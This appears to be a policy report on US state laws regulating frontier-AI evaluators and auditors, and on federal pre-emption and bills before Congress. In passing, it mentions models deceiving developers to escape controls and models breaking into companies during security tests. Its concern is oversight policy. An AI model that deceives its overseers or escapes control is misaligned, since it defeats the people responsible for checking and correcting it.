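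For now, accrediting evaluators' conduct would be easier to justify than accrediting their verdicts on whether models are safe. Inspectors can already check whether an evaluator isolates its tests, discloses its conflicts of interest and reports accidents promptly. Inspectors making these checks might have found Irregular's open connection. A looser scheme based mainly on technical skill would quite possibly have accredited Irregular in 2025, and the firm's customers might then have checked its test environment even less.

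## State AI laws and federal pre-emption in the United States

California and Illinois have started to regulate the people who check AI systems. In September 2026 California enacted two laws, one to recognise qualified evaluators and one to register auditors. Illinois had already passed a law requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. State officials don't report to the White House, so their oversight could continue if federal oversight failed. But Congress can override state laws, and at least one proposal circulating there would override some of these.

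### How states came to act first

American states can regulate companies that do business in them unless federal law pre-empts the state rules, and Congress has never passed a general law on frontier AI. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state legislators shifted from making developers liable for harm to requiring them to disclose more, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill share several features. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI.

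Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's law on recognising evaluators, presented it as a substitute for federal action. In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the foundation of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

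### Who must comply and who enforces

| Law | Who must comply | What someone checks | Who enforces | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Their expertise, methods and independence | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells a "covered" AI audit | Their registration, conduct and conflicts of interest | The same agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
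| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the compute threshold, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety frameworks, incident reports and ownership | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same developers as in New York | The same subjects, plus an annual independent audit | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

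When the RAISE Act takes effect, developers will have to report a critical safety incident to New York's new office within 72 hours. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Every three months, the largest developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must file a statement of who owns them before operating a frontier model in New York, and they share the cost of running the office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the office has broad power to write regulations. New York could therefore add detail without a new law.

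### California's rules for auditors

Under SB 813, California will recognise "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they intend to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Because the state approves the organisation rather than a particular test, an approved evaluator could drop a faulty benchmark without a change in the law. The agency must also review its criteria regularly. Both features make the rules easier to correct later, which Collingridge would probably have favoured.

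Nobody has to hire a recognised organisation. If an AI system harms someone and the case reaches court, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but is not conclusive. This reduces the risk that a company will use a certificate to avoid liability. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law omits the commission, so California will judge evaluators without defining an acceptable level of safety.

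Under AB 1405, nobody may sell a covered audit from 2029 without registering, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The legislature weakened AB 1405's independence rules before passing it. Versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, and adds a general ban on interests that could impair their objectivity.

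Licensed accountants are exempt from some of AB 1405's requirements because a state board already regulates them. This avoids duplicate regulation but could make market entry easier for accounting firms than for small technical evaluators.

### What an Illinois audit will cover

An Illinois auditor will report whether a developer has substantially complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor will also assess the developer's internal controls. Neither task requires testing a model. A developer with a vague framework could follow it, pass the audit and still release a dangerous system.

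The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a late version of the bill, gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the documents on the premises. This version doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

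California's AB 1405 is broader because it also covers business and employment relationships that could impair an auditor's objectivity. But neither law removes the main conflict. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. The article also reports a proposal for companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed.

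Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist specifically for frontier AI. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate AI audit and whether California should require evaluators to work inside the leading companies. Illinois developers will need auditors a year before California's registry has to open. The methods of the first few firms they hire may become the standard that later auditors have to meet, as happened with credit ratings.

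### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress can decide how much states may still regulate. It can set a federal minimum, which lets states require more, or a federal maximum, which does not. If Congress required developers to undergo an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its annual audit under a federal minimum but not under a federal maximum.

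A federal minimum would be harder to apply than it sounds. A state law might require more frequent audits than the federal law but cover fewer subjects, and a judge would probably have to decide whether it was stricter.

Illinois and New York have already prepared for a federal law by letting developers use some federal rules to satisfy state ones. In Illinois, a suitable federal rule must match the state's requirements on incident reports, catastrophic risks and independent audits. In New York, the option covers only incident reports. A developer that chooses a federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law, so the state can still penalise the developer. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would also have accepted the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

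### If the federal evaluator stopped work

Suppose Congress creates an agency in 2027 to test every large model before release. Two years later, a new administration dismisses the agency's leaders. The testing stops, much as the existing federal centre stopped publishing in 2026, but the law that created the agency remains in force.

| Check | Under a federal minimum | Under a federal maximum on the same subjects |
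|---|---|---|
| Federal test before release | Stops | Stops |
| Illinois's annual audit | Continues | Remains blocked |
| Incident reports to New York and Illinois | Continue | Remain blocked |
| State duty to publish a framework | Continues | Remains blocked |
| California's register of auditors | Continues | Depends on whether the law also covers auditors |

Under the maximum, the federal statute would keep blocking state laws whether or not the agency did its work. Illinois would have to wait for Congress to change the statute. Because its audits were not due to begin until 2028, the state would then have to start without ever having carried one out.

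A federal minimum would preserve more state law, but that law would not replace the federal test. An Illinois auditor could catch a developer breaking its own rules, but would be much less likely to discover that a model could design a virus, because the law doesn't require the auditor to check for this. A federal minimum would also let states add their own tests, but they would need skilled staff and access to unreleased models, and the most sensitive cyber tests require federal security clearances.

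The option to follow federal rules creates another gap. New York's office must withdraw its approval if a federal rule no longer meets the state's conditions. But those conditions concern what the rule requires and is meant to do, so a rule could meet them even if no federal official was reading the reports. The New York State Senate text partly closes this gap by requiring developers to send New York a copy of every incident report they make under the federal rule.

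Congress could set uniform national rules and still keep state laws as a backup. It could block state laws only while the federal evaluator does its work, and let them take effect again automatically if the evaluator misses its deadlines for, say, six months. Companies would complain, with some reason, about preparing for state rules that might never apply.

### The proposals before Congress

| Proposal | Who examines models or developers | Who can stop a model | Effect on state laws |
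|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, reported revision | Independent auditors | Under the original bill, the Commerce Secretary | Overrides only less strict laws |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | No provision reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks | Overrides some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

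The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Trahan, Obernolte's co-author, has since been rewriting the bill. Her version would set a federal minimum and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

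Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model has dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, as MeriTalk notes. That prevents an understaffed agency from holding up every release, but if the NSA stopped reviewing models altogether, developers could still release each one after the review period. The bill would therefore work much better alongside state checks than in place of them.

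Anthropic's draft follows a framework the company published in June, which covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale, which the state laws do not. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably and soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

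According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft bill would remove any power to suspend a model from every federal agency except the Department of Commerce. There is a case for requiring a judge, since an official with an emergency power could use it to punish a company the administration disliked. But if Commerce did nothing with an evaluator's warning, no other federal agency could act on it, and the bill might already have displaced state laws on the same subjects. The draft is early and private, and Anthropic could still change it.

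### The White House and the new Congress

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override those in conflict with his policy. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. The president can't displace a state law by executive order. A court must rule that the state law violates the Constitution or existing federal law, or Congress must pass a new law that overrides it. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether letting developers follow federal rules will protect states from a challenge.

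Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. They are unlikely to pass the kind of pre-emption the White House wants, but they also can't easily pass a strict federal minimum over Trump's opposition. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour.

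The state laws will therefore probably stay in force for now unless a court blocks them. The elections may also lead to more of them, since Democrats won full control of six more states. Democrats also took the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, but none of those states has a frontier AI law to enforce. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, is moving to the House, where he wants federal safety requirements with independently verified standards.

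### One regime or several?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether the world needs one AI organisation or several. They drew on the history of international bodies, but much of their reasoning also applies to states within one country.

A single regime costs less than several separate bodies, which duplicate work, compete for the same scarce experts, and hold more meetings than small charities can afford to attend. Separate bodies may also impose conflicting duties. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to fix the conflict with climate policy. A central body with real authority, such as the World Trade Organization, can settle such conflicts and influence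 rules well beyond its own subject.

Large regimes are slow, though. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A single regime also gives lobbyists one target and puts many issues at risk if it fails. A system of several bodies would fail as badly only if all of them broke down at once. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design matters more than the number of bodies, but warned that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggested rules that expire or come up for renegotiation at set dates.

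An AI developer can't avoid New York's law simply by moving its headquarters to a state with milder rules, because the law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in New York. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. Companies can still influence which rules spread from state to state. New York switched to much of California's milder text because, Hochul said, the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The switch removed a stricter alternative before anyone had tried it.

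Having separate state regimes also makes it harder to see patterns of errors across states. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examined the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Different states chose different tools, so no single fault could affect the whole country, but nobody tracked errors across states. Rost rated these arrangements alone, and sentencing software is far simpler than frontier AI. Still, New York and Illinois could have the same problem, because each will receive its own confidential incident reports and will be allowed, but not required, to share them with other governments.

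Trial and error, another common reason for letting states act separately, will work less well here than usual. Researchers often compare a state that adopts a policy with one that doesn't. But Illinois will audit the same few companies that operate in California and New York, so researchers will have no similar unaudited group and will mostly have to compare those companies before and after 2028.

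### Do the state laws really differ?

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) identifies one template in three states and calls it a de facto national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
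| Compute threshold and revenue test | 10^26 operations, $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Subjects in a framework | Ten | Same ten | Same ten |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |

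The word "template" fits this evidence better. Because the laws share a template, complying in several states costs less than companies sometimes suggest. A developer can publish much the same framework and transparency report for all three states, and the additional requirements are mostly filings, fees and the Illinois audit.

All three laws use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident, so they have the same gaps. Most of the definition concerns events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In 2026, models broke into real companies during security tests, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident might count as deception of that kind. The break-ins through Irregular's test environment probably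 wouldn't, so a developer could lawfully have chosen not to report them to any of the three states.

Suppose three states' laws each miss 20 per cent of dangerous events, and three-quarters of those misses come from wording that all three share. Together the laws would miss just over 15 per cent, and adding a fourth law with the same wording would barely change that. An audit that caught a third of the shared misses would lower the figure to about 10 per cent.

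The states differ more in who enforces their laws. New York put its office inside a financial regulator, Illinois chose its emergency management agency, and each state's voters elect their own attorney general. Political pressure that silenced a federal evaluator would not affect all these officials in the same way. But they are not fully independent checks, because each works mainly from documents that developers supply, and a single act of Congress or Supreme Court decision could disable all three laws.

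Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. Copying California's text would make compliance easier and might help a bill pass. But either state would add more to the country's oversight by requiring something new, such as reports of serious security breaches that injured nobody.
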